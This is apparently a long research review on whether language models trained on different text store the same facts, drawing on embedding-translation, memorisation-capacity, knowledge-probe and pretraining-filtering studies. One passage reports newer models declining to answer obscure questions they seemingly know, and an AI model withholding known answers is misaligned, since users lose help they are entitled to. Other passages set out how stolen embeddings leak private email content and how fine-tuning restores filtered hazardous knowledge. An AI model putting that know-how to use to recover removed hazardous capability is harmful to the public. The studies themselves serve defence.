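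The way the adapter is trained probably explains the noise result. A natural method is to train it on the task itself, which *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls task loss matching. If every cluster of noise goes with one label, the adapter probably only has to learn to map each cluster to a representation that the receiving network's later layers already classify with that label. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to stitching's failure to account for invariances, which are changes in an input that leave a model's representation the same. These studies concern image classifiers, so they don't measure how many facts two language models share, but they do weaken the claim that compatible representations must carry the same information.

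### Translating embeddings from one model to another

One experimental result seems to contradict this, because in it shared geometry does reveal private information. A text embedding model turns a whole passage into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. Search systems store these embeddings in databases. Two models' embeddings are normally incompatible, even for the same passage. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, which translates between two models' embeddings without needing examples of the same passage embedded by both.

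Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million passages encoded by one model and a million different passages encoded by another. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them harder to distinguish. Translating an embedding there and back must return roughly the original, and passages that were close together before translation must stay close afterwards. For one pair of models, the translator picked out the correct embedding in 91% of cases, but in none when they dropped either of these last two requirements.

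The translator converts one model's embedding of an unseen passage, and the result is matched to the nearest of 8,192 embeddings from the other model. For GTR and GTE, which are built on different base networks, the match was correct 93% of the time in one direction and 91% in the other. Without translation, it was practically never correct. This is good evidence for premise 1 as it applies to text models, since the translator had little information beyond the shape of the two collections of embeddings.

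Jha and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that encoded them. They translated the embeddings into a known model's format and used existing tools to recover the topics of tweets and the diseases in patient records. They also reconstructed partial text from 50 emails of the energy company Enron. For the best pair of models, the reconstructions revealed some of the content of 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. The details included names, dates and lunch orders.

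The lunch orders came from the emails, not from the second model. The first model encoded an email containing an order as a list of numbers, and traces of the order remained after those numbers were translated into the second model's representation. If nobody had encoded that email, an attacker could not have learned the order by querying the second model, however similar the two models' geometry was.

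The translator correctly placed "alveolar periostitis", a disease that appeared nowhere in its own training data. This is impressive, and it is also what a shared geometry should allow. The information about the disease came from outside the translator. The patient record contained the information that this patient had the disease, and Jha and colleagues supplied the name in a list of 2,673 disease descriptions that the second model encoded for comparison.

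The method performed poorly in some cases. When it translated between models built on different base networks, at least one correct disease appeared among the ten nearest descriptions for only 9% to 36% of patient records, compared with 76% to 100% when one model encoded both the records and the descriptions. Translations to and from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, identified the right passage from almost never to 72% of the time. That fits the idea that differences in information limit alignment, though CLIP differs from the other models in several ways. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear transformations. A linear map between two lists of 768 numbers has about 590,000 parameters, which leaves very little room to store a large collection of facts.

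This is a serious security problem for anyone who stores embeddings of private documents. It doesn't support premise 2, because the stolen database already contained the secret.

### When other evidence can restore a missing association

The best reply to these arguments is that learning a fact rarely depends on a single sentence. Evidence of the fact appears in many places, so a model that misses one piece may recover the association from others. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this happens and proves why.

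Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January. Karkada and colleagues explain the circle by the fact that how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They took a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, removed every entry that paired one month with another, and computed a representation of 1,000 numbers per word from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also an ordinary verb.)

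The other 24,988 words made this possible. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". The time of year affects so many words that it produces a strong pattern across the whole table, and the 12 × 12 missing entries hardly disturb it. In a simplified model, Karkada and colleagues prove that the pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words increases, while the damage from the deletion stays the same size.

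The recovery also depends on compression. A representation with 1,000 numbers per word can't reproduce such a large table entry by entry, so it keeps the broad patterns and loses small irregularities, including the gap where the months should be. If it had as many numbers per word as there are words, it could reproduce the table exactly, including the gap. This result is about simple word embeddings, and large language models may behave differently, but it counts against the idea that capacity alone fills every gap.

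The reply therefore succeeds for the order of the months, and premise 2 is nearly true in that case. The order consists of which months lie near which, so a model that has recovered the geometry has recovered the order. But two separately trained models would both recover it because both collections still mention skiing in December, and this shared evidence is also what makes their representations similar.

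The founding year of Quillbeck is harder to infer. If the remaining text describes the town's Georgian market hall and its early wigmakers, a model may well place the founding in the eighteenth century, but nothing in that evidence favours 1742 over 1741. To determine the exact year, the model would need something as specific as the report of the bicentenary. It could not even approximate a telephone number, because the number follows no pattern that other words share.

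Experiments on trained language models give the reply partial support. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares small models trained on full text with models trained after text supporting particular facts was removed. Accuracy on the facts that the full text supported fell by only 3.7 percentage points for one collection and 3.2 for Wikipedia. Perhaps other text made up for most of the loss. But accuracy was low to begin with (the full Wikipedia model scored 13.4% on the whole test), so it had little room to fall. Still, the full model appeared to have learned 52 facts in the first case and 261 in the second that its filtered counterpart had not. Some of these may be noise, since the questions were multiple-choice and the filtered models did better on some of them. Any that are real are counterexamples to the idea that models with closely similar training must learn the same facts.

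Programming languages should be a favourable case for inferring missing knowledge, since they have so much in common. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tests a model with 7 billion parameters whose training text had almost no Rust, a language for writing fast and reliable software. Its Rust code compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text. The filtered model had therefore learned something about Rust, though about 259,000 tokens of it had slipped past the filter and may have helped. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the rates were 37.4% and 41.1%. In this second round, the filtered model needed only 13% to 28% as much Rust text to reach given levels of accuracy as the other model had needed. General skill replaced much of the specific data, but most of the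 gap closed only after the filtered model was trained on text that included Rust.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model also still scored well below the unfiltered version on proxy knowledge, even after both were given practice with the test's format.

Whether a model can restore a missing association from the remaining evidence depends a good deal on how much a developer removes. Karkada and colleagues found that a few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. If a filter deleted only the sentences that pair two months, a model could still recover the circle from text about snow, beaches and hurricanes. If the filter removed that text too, the model would have little more than the number words to work from.

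## How many facts a model can store, and whether different models store the same ones

Storing an incompressible fact, such as Quillbeck's founding year, uses some of a model's parameters. If large models could store everything in their training text, models trained on mostly the same text could hold mostly the same facts, and the representation version's conclusion would hardly depend on convergence. If they can't, each model stores only some of the facts, and two models may store different ones.

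### Counting facts in bits

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit can identify one of two equally likely options, and b bits can identify one of 2ᵇ. If a town's founding year is equally likely to be any of 500 years, storing the exact year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. In principle, a fact that follows from another stored fact needs no extra bits.

It is hard to say how many bits of knowledge real text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people. They gave each person a birth date (from 67,200 possibilities), a birth city (from 200), a university (from 300), a subject (from 100), an employer (from 263) and a pronoun (from two). Taking the logarithm of each number gives the bits:

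16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04 + 1 ≈ 47.6

Each biography also mentioned the city where the person worked, but this adds no information because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters. The person's name adds 11 or 12 bits, bringing the total to about 60 bits per person, or 6 million bits for 100,000 people.

Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into short English biographies and trained models of many sizes on them from scratch. They used how accurately each model reproduced the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters. A model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a capacity of 2.2 bits per parameter.

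With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across different model sizes, shapes and types of data. At that rate, about 3 million parameters could hold the facts about all 100,000 people. The models could also answer direct questions, such as when somebody was born, so they had not just memorised sentences. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, did not reduce the capacity. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter, so a heavily compressed copy of an open-weight model may store fewer facts than the original.

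"Enough training" meant that each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different words. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris and colleagues later estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models (2025, cited in Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*). They trained their models on random sequences, not on facts in English sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

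The paper by Basareh and colleagues, from October 2026, seems at first to find a far larger capacity. They looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of N random facts without a single error. The smallest sufficient width d (the length of the model's internal lists of numbers) closely followed

d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only from about 3 to about 19. For large N, each extra unit of width multiplies the number of facts a model can store by about 1.4, so a slightly wider model might seem able to store almost anything.

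However, these models also contain a table that grows with the data, because it has one row for every entity the facts mention. For the largest set, this table made up 99% of the parameters. That set had 16,640 entities, so specifying one as the answer takes about 14 bits, and specifying all 49,920 answers takes about 700,000 bits. The model had roughly 321,000 parameters, which gives 2.2 bits per parameter. Across the six largest sets, Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. This agrees well with the 2024 estimate, even though they tuned the training much more carefully and showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times. Their models were tiny, and it is unknown whether the pattern holds for large ones.

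### How much room one text takes

A text of 5,000 words has about 30,000 characters. English carries very roughly 1 bit per character, because anyone who knows the language can guess many of the letters in advance. A model that already knows English would therefore need about 30,000 bits to store the text word for word. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes 15,000 parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this is

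15,000 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0002%.

At 1 bit per parameter it would be 0.0004%, and at 3.6 bits about 0.0001%.

If a token averages four characters and each character carries about one bit of information, the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used contain about 2.2 trillion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, their 6.9-billion-parameter models can each store about 14 billion bits, or about 0.6% of that text. Storing only the facts and not the wording would take far less room. Allen-Zhu and Li guess, but have not measured, that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

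Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, made a similar estimate for Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts of the form "SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk". They found that the number of facts small models could memorise rose in proportion to their parameter count. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 passes through the data to learn all of Wikidata. The largest model they used to establish the trend had half a billion parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation.

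No model therefore has the capacity to store everything, but knowing a model's capacity barely helps determine whether it stores a particular text. A developer can't argue that a 7-billion-parameter model is too small to contain a particular page, because a page takes up almost no room. Even a large model doesn't necessarily contain that page.

### Repetition

If there is room for any one page but not for all of them, something has to determine which ones a model keeps. Much of the answer is repetition. Lu and colleagues found that below about 35 passes through the data, their models could hardly memorise any facts accurately. The number of facts then rose steeply and levelled off at around 1,000 passes. Developers usually train a large model on most of its text only about once, so a fact gets its repetitions from appearing in many documents. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through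 Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. The opening date of a village museum might come up twice. (Larger models may need fewer repetitions than the small ones that Lu and colleagues tested.)

Rare facts are also at greater risk of being lost during later training. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one set of facts and then on another, the second set overwrote much of the first. A frequent fact soon reappears in the training data, so the model can relearn it, but a rare one may not.

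How many facts a model stores also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk. This cut the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. So two models of the same size could be trained on the same page the same number of times, and only one of them might store its facts.

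A lack of room for the single page still doesn't explain the loss. Even if each parameter stored only a twentieth of a bit, the 5,000-word text would need 600,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of the 7-billion-parameter model.

The direction in which a sentence states a fact can also matter. Lu and colleagues trained models to give a company's registration number and also to name the company from its number. Learning both directions used about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues found that symmetric relations, such as being someone's sibling, took less capacity, but only after extensive tuning. If a similar inefficiency affects large models, two of them could be trained on the same fact, stated in opposite directions, and each fail questions that the other can answer.

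### Testing models on increasingly obscure facts

These experiments used small models and artificial training. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead tested 201 finished models from 27 developers on incompressible facts. (The author is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, not the co-author of *Physics of Language Models*.)

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions range from the capital of Norway (tier 1) and the year of the Battle of Hastings (tier 3) to the founding date of Eliot, Maine (tier 5) and the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (tier 7). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, but it could not reliably write hard ones because a model can only write questions about facts it knows. Li therefore took the harder questions from Wikidata and from computer scientists' publication records.

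Six models of increasing size determined the tiers, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, or to tier 7 if none did. Li later removed 89 faulty questions, mostly because two people or places shared a name. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns none. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

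Li used 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, to work out how knowledge depends on size. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the best fit is

score ≈ 24.2% + 15.9% × log₁₀ N.

The line predicts a score of 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 54% for one with 70 billion. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and size explains 91% of the variation in scores. Li mainly uses the line to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, with a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction.

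The trend over time matters more to the question of shared facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew hardly more than older ones of the same size. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the true change may well be zero. Under the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If that had held for these facts, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Models of a given size did improve by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test that depends heavily on reasoning.

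A model can thus become more capable without knowing a larger number of obscure facts. GPT-4o-mini answered 25% of tier 5 correctly, compared with 48% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both refused about equally often, so refusals don't explain the gap. Li suggests that the newer model scored lower because it is smaller. This makes it hard to claim that all "sufficiently capable" models contain a given fact, because a developer can reach the same level of reasoning with a much smaller store of facts than a few years ago.

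The largest models all know the common facts, and they differ on the rare ones:

| Model | Tier 3 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 98% | 94% | 72% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 67% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 91% | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 82% | 58% | 22% |
| Grok-3 | 98% | 86% | 47% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) | 97% | 84% | 46% | 18% |
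| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 99% | 81% | 38% | 12% |
| GLM-5 | 97% | 82% | 30% | 19% |

("Thinking" means that the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. The table leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 94% on tier 6, because its own correct answers defined that tier.)

The tier 7 scores are hard to interpret. SmolLM2-360M, with only 362 million parameters, scored 18%, about the same as GPT-5.5. It can't know these facts as well as GPT-5.5 does, so a score near 20% must include a lot of luck or error. Li also attributes part of the tier 7 results to lucky guesses and to questions that belong in an easier tier. Tier 6 is more reliable, since SmolLM2-360M scored only 8% there.

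DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1,600 billion parameters, more than Lu and colleagues estimated a model would need to store all of Wikidata. It still failed on more than half of the questions in tier 6, where about 70% of questions came from Wikidata. If their estimate is roughly right, the model had room for these facts, but they didn't appear often enough in its training data for it to learn them.

Li's analysis of which facts the models knew also suggests this. For 78 places and institutions with available data, visits to the English Wikipedia page correlated strongly with recognition (0.77). But fame helps models learn names more than founding years, because a famous bridge appears in thousands of texts and few of them give the year it opened. Models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time for the most prominent entities, compared with 30% and 26% for the most obscure.

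Founding years of academic journals were easier than the journals' fame would predict, and founding years of towns were the hardest of all the types Li compared. A town's name appears in weather reports, football results and bus timetables, while its founding date may appear only in the history section of one article. Models are therefore especially likely to miss Quillbeck's founding year. Li didn't count how often the facts appeared in the training text, which the developers of most of these models don't publish. The role of repetition is therefore an inference, though it fits the controlled experiments.

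*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by a single author, Li, who directed the work by voice while a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring in an earlier version did not match its description, and Li changed the scoring in response. The paper also contradicts itself on whether its questions are public. The overall relationship between scores and model size is probably sound, because it is based on many models and Li cites earlier studies that found the same pattern, but small differences between individual models are much less reliable.

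### Facts that a model knows but won't give

A refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer in this test, and some models refuse often. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1% overall and Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, but Opus 4.7 fell to 67.6% and Opus 4.8 to 61.9%. Taken literally, the line from the open models would imply that Opus 4.8 is less than a fifth of the size of Opus 4.6.

Li doesn't believe that Opus 4.8 forgot the facts Opus 4.6 knew. On tier 5, Opus 4.6 answered 77% of questions correctly and 7% incorrectly, while Opus 4.8 answered 41% correctly and 4% incorrectly. If the newer model had forgotten the facts but still tried to answer, its wrong answers should have increased. Instead, the share of questions declined rose from roughly a sixth to more than half.

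This doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 still stores the missing facts, since a model might refuse because it no longer stores them. Opus 4.1 provides better evidence. On tier 5, it scored 25% when it answered directly and 71% when it could reason first. The parameters were the same both times, and reasoning alone can't produce the founding year of a small museum, so the facts must have been in the model when it declined to give them. Such large gains are unusual, though. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning first added only 2.3 points on average and lowered some scores.

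A low score is therefore only a lower limit on what a model has stored. Two models can appear to store different facts when the real difference is how often they refuse to answer. A confident wrong answer is better evidence that a fact is missing than a refusal is.

### Whether two models know the same rare facts

Wrong answers can show differences between models that refusals can't explain. On tier 6, GPT-5.5 earned credit on 67% of the questions, and GLM-5 gave wrong answers to 60%. These shares add up to 127%, so on at least about 27% of the questions, GPT-5.5 had at least part of the right answer and GLM-5 got it wrong.

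GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest tier 6 score in the table, but it also gave wrong answers to 27% of that tier's questions. GLM-5 might not count as "sufficiently capable", but a threshold that also excluded GPT-5.5 Pro would exclude every model in the table.

Li also compares pairs of models on the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6. One measure of overlap is the number of questions both models answered correctly divided by the number at least one of them did. Among 15 leading models, this overlap is consistently higher for pairs from the same developer than for pairs from different developers. Across all the models Li tested, though, the overlaps for the two kinds of pair cover largely the same range.

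High overlap between strong models follows partly from their high scores. GPT-5.5 answered 95% of tier 5 correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 91%, so they must share correct answers to at least 86% of the questions, even if they never missed the same one. On tier 6, where they scored 67% and 60%, they could share anywhere from 27% to 60%, and would share about 40% if their correct answers were independent. Li therefore also divides the actual overlap by the overlap expected by chance.

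The way Li chose the questions makes the models' knowledge look more alike than it is. Li dropped any question that a smaller model on the six-model ladder answered correctly and a larger one didn't, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Suppose Qwen 3 learned Quillbeck's founding year from a local newspaper that wasn't in Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data. Li would have dropped that question for the same reason that it shows the two models storing different facts. After enough of these deletions, each model on the ladder appears to store every fact that the smaller ones do, plus some more.

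Li filters out these cases on the grounds that they usually come from ambiguous questions or marking mistakes. That is probably true of many of them, and a small model will sometimes guess correctly. But nobody can tell from the published results how many of the dropped questions reflected real differences in knowledge.

### Why shared wrong answers are a different matter

Li also measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both answered wrongly without refusing. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to have the same underlying parameters, did so 56% of the time. For pairs of models from different developers, the median rate was zero and the average was 2%.

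This isn't evidence that different developers' models know different facts. A founding year has one correct value and hundreds of incorrect ones, so two models that don't know it will usually guess different years. If two models know the same 300 of the 400 facts and guess separately on the other 100, they may not share a single wrong answer, even though their knowledge is identical.

The result does count against the idea that capable models are all becoming the same model. If they were, they should also make many of the same mistakes, as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro do. Models from different developers apparently share many facts, but not whatever determines their guesses.

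(Multiple-choice tests can give a different impression. With four options, two models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong option a third of the time by luck alone, and more often if one of the options is tempting.)

### What makes models share facts

The simplest cause is that developers train on much of the same text. Every model in the table scored at least 97% on tier 3, whoever made it. Any large collection of English web text will contain the date of the Battle of Hastings many times. Rarer facts are less likely to appear in every collection often enough for a model to learn them, and scores on tier 6 range from 30% to 72%.

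Common sources can also lead models to share mistakes, or apparent mistakes. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, while Wikipedia gave 2017. Li corrected a handful of such errors in the answer key, and all the affected questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5 because models that had seemed wrong were right. Those models had given the same answers as one another, most likely because they had learned from similar pages. If a popular website had the wrong date instead, the models would agree in the same way but be wrong.

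Another cause is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, which can pass on both facts and errors. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different developers and found a small number that gave the same wrong answer unusually often. The clearest case was ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Its wrong answers matched those of GPT-4o, Llama 3, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max 36% to 50% of the time, which suggests that its training text included the outputs of several models. Llama 3.1 also matched many others, probably because developers often used it to generate training text in 2024.

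Other cases are less convincing. There were only 21 questions that GPT-5 and Grok-4 both got wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to eight of them (38%). Among thousands of pairs, a few will match by coincidence, and Li accepts that this match may have an innocent explanation.

Distillation can undo a developer's decision to leave information out of the training text. A developer might remove every page about Quillbeck, then add a million answers written by another model that had been trained on those pages. If some of those answers mention 1742, the training text contains the fact again.

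Shared text and distillation lead models to hold the same fact by passing it to each of them, so a model that never received the fact need not hold it. The representation version depends on a stronger claim, that a capable enough model will hold the fact whatever text its developer chose. Almost every model stores the fact that Oslo is the capital of Norway because every web-sized collection of text includes it, not because a model needs it to become good at mathematics or programming.

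Both explanations predict that models will agree on facts that appear everywhere, so results on the easy tiers don't favor either one. Rare facts help distinguish the two, at least partly. If capability itself gave models these facts, newer and more capable models of a given size should know more of them, and the strongest models should have few gaps. Li found almost no improvement over time at a given size, and large gaps on tier 6 even among the strongest models. Both results fit the common-cause explanation better.

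None of Li's questions concern hazardous information, so we don't know which tiers it would fall into. If a piece of it is as widespread as the date of a famous battle, practically every large model trained on unfiltered web text will have stored it. If it is as obscure as the facts in tier 6, only some models will have it. A long procedure may be useless if one detail is missing. Suppose a recipe for an elaborate cake depends on ten obscure details, and a model has a 67% chance of knowing each one. If the details come from ten unrelated sources, the model will know all of them only about 2% of the time (0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.018). If all ten come from the same page, the chance could be close to 67%, because a model that learned one detail from that page probably learned the others.

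Developers differ in many ways besides their choice of text, so comparing finished models can't fully show whether they store the same facts because they were trained on the same text or because every capable model must store them. A cleaner test is to train two models in the same way, one with the text in question and one without it.

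## Removing hazardous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch with the same design and number of tokens, but removed text on dual-use biology (biology that can be used to help or harm) from some models' training data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the strictest test of proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. If every sufficiently capable model must hold the same hazardous information, the filtered models should have acquired it anyway.

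How far that result extends depends a good deal on the filter, because a model can still learn from whatever gets past it.

### How a filter chooses what to remove

A pretraining collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and having a large model judge each one would cost too much. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built their filter in two stages.

The first stage is a keyword search. A language model extracted characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject, and a program then searched the whole training collection for those terms. Any document with fewer than two of them stayed in without further review, including 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The search takes little compute, but it can't distinguish a laboratory manual from a newspaper article that uses two of the same terms.

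The second stage is a classifier, a small model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads each document that the keyword search flagged and estimates the probability that the document is about the unwanted subject. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

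At any threshold, a filter will miss some unwanted documents and remove some acceptable ones. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the recall of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier at 98% and its precision at 44%.

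Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about cheese-making, and 10,000 of the one million documents in a collection explain how to make cheese. At such rates, the filter catches 9,800 of the 10,000 and misses 200. Since only 44% of the documents it removes are about cheese-making, it removes 9,800 / 0.44 ≈ 22,300 documents in total. About 12,500 of these are about other things, perhaps goats or yoghurt.

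O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the more specialised documents in the final stage of training. The keyword list alone determined what this filter removed, although Shilov and colleagues attribute the loss of over 8% of the data to the classifier's low precision. The weak filter handled the pretraining documents the same way and used the classifier only in the final stage, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

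### What the filtered models didn't know

A model could do fairly well on WMDP-Bio, the public test of proxy knowledge, by noticing patterns in the answers, without knowing any biology. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

They therefore made two stricter versions. The first drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions. The second has 1,076 cloze questions, in which the options never appear together. The researchers separately measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer has the highest result.

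The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze questions. They did better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, though worse than the unfiltered model. They may have kept some faint knowledge that only the multiple-choice format brings out, or those questions may still contain shortcuts.

A failed experiment from the same project makes the shortcut explanation more likely. O'Brien and colleagues took the scientific documents that had supplied the keyword list, had a language model rewrite them to contain false information, and trained filtered models on the results. They hoped this would further reduce the models' hazardous knowledge, but the models' scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct answers, so they suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

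O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on 53 subjects outside biology, on everyday physical reasoning and on reading comprehension, and found no overall loss of ability. This matters because a filter that damaged a model's general abilities could also leave it ignorant of the hazardous material.

But the experiment favoured the filter in one way, because the keyword list came from documents collected by the makers of WMDP, who also produced the test questions. A developer who has to define a hazardous subject without such a close match may leave more of it in the training data. All the models were also weaker than the better open-weight models of similar size, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio.

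### Putting the information back

Because anyone can modify an open-weight model, O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models by training them further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

The researchers also trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. The filtered models' proxy scores didn't change. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful text, soon recovered much of their proxy knowledge. Unrelated text can't have taught them those facts, so circuit breaking must have suppressed knowledge that the models still held, whereas the filtered models had nothing comparable to recover.

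The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that retraining one of these 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost less than 100 dollars if a suitable collection of text were already available. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining the text could be the real obstacle. WMDP's developers reported spending over 200,000 dollars on their datasets and tests, which contain only proxy knowledge.

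Maiwald and colleagues studied the same question in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost roughly 80 dollars for the largest model.

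These are serious limits on filtering as a safeguard, but they aren't evidence that the filtered models already held the information, because someone has to supply the data the developer removed to put it back. Similarly, someone could train Model C, which had never encountered Quillbeck, on the town's brochure. Model C could then give the founding year, but only because it was in the brochure.

The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, as Model C could with the brochure. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a layperson without the abstract and easy with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its models' parameters private could benefit from this by training one filtered model for everybody and connecting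 it to a database of the removed material for users it trusts.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Other filters have removed much less. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained models in pairs, one with and one without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed documents with others, so both models in a pair were trained on the same number of documents.

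At a medium model size, which they don't specify, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points either way, and at the extremes of those margins the reduction would be 25% or 41%. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and highlighted this one, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. They found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, natural science, code or prose.

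The filtered model therefore kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This is weak evidence that filtering failed to remove most of the knowledge, as a defender of the original argument could claim, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and the test can't distinguish specialised knowledge from ordinary chemistry, good guesswork or shortcuts in the questions. Chen and colleagues don't say what share of the documents they removed, so it is hard to tell whether their filter removed a smaller share than O'Brien and colleagues' or was less accurate.

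Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. The large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest, at 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall (1 is perfect). A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94 and needed little enough computation to run on the whole collection. The researchers added the higher-scoring classifier as a second check to improve the filter, but the model trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They think that real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones used in the comparison.

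### Filtering words instead of whole documents

When a document contains both hazardous and harmless text, a filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either let the hazardous text through or lose the harmless text. The language model GPT-2, from 2019, learned some basic French in a similar way. Its developers trained it on English pages, but some of those pages quoted a sentence or two of French, which was too little to be caught by a filter that looked only at the main language of each page. Because the French was in the training text, this example doesn't show that models acquire information that was left out of it.

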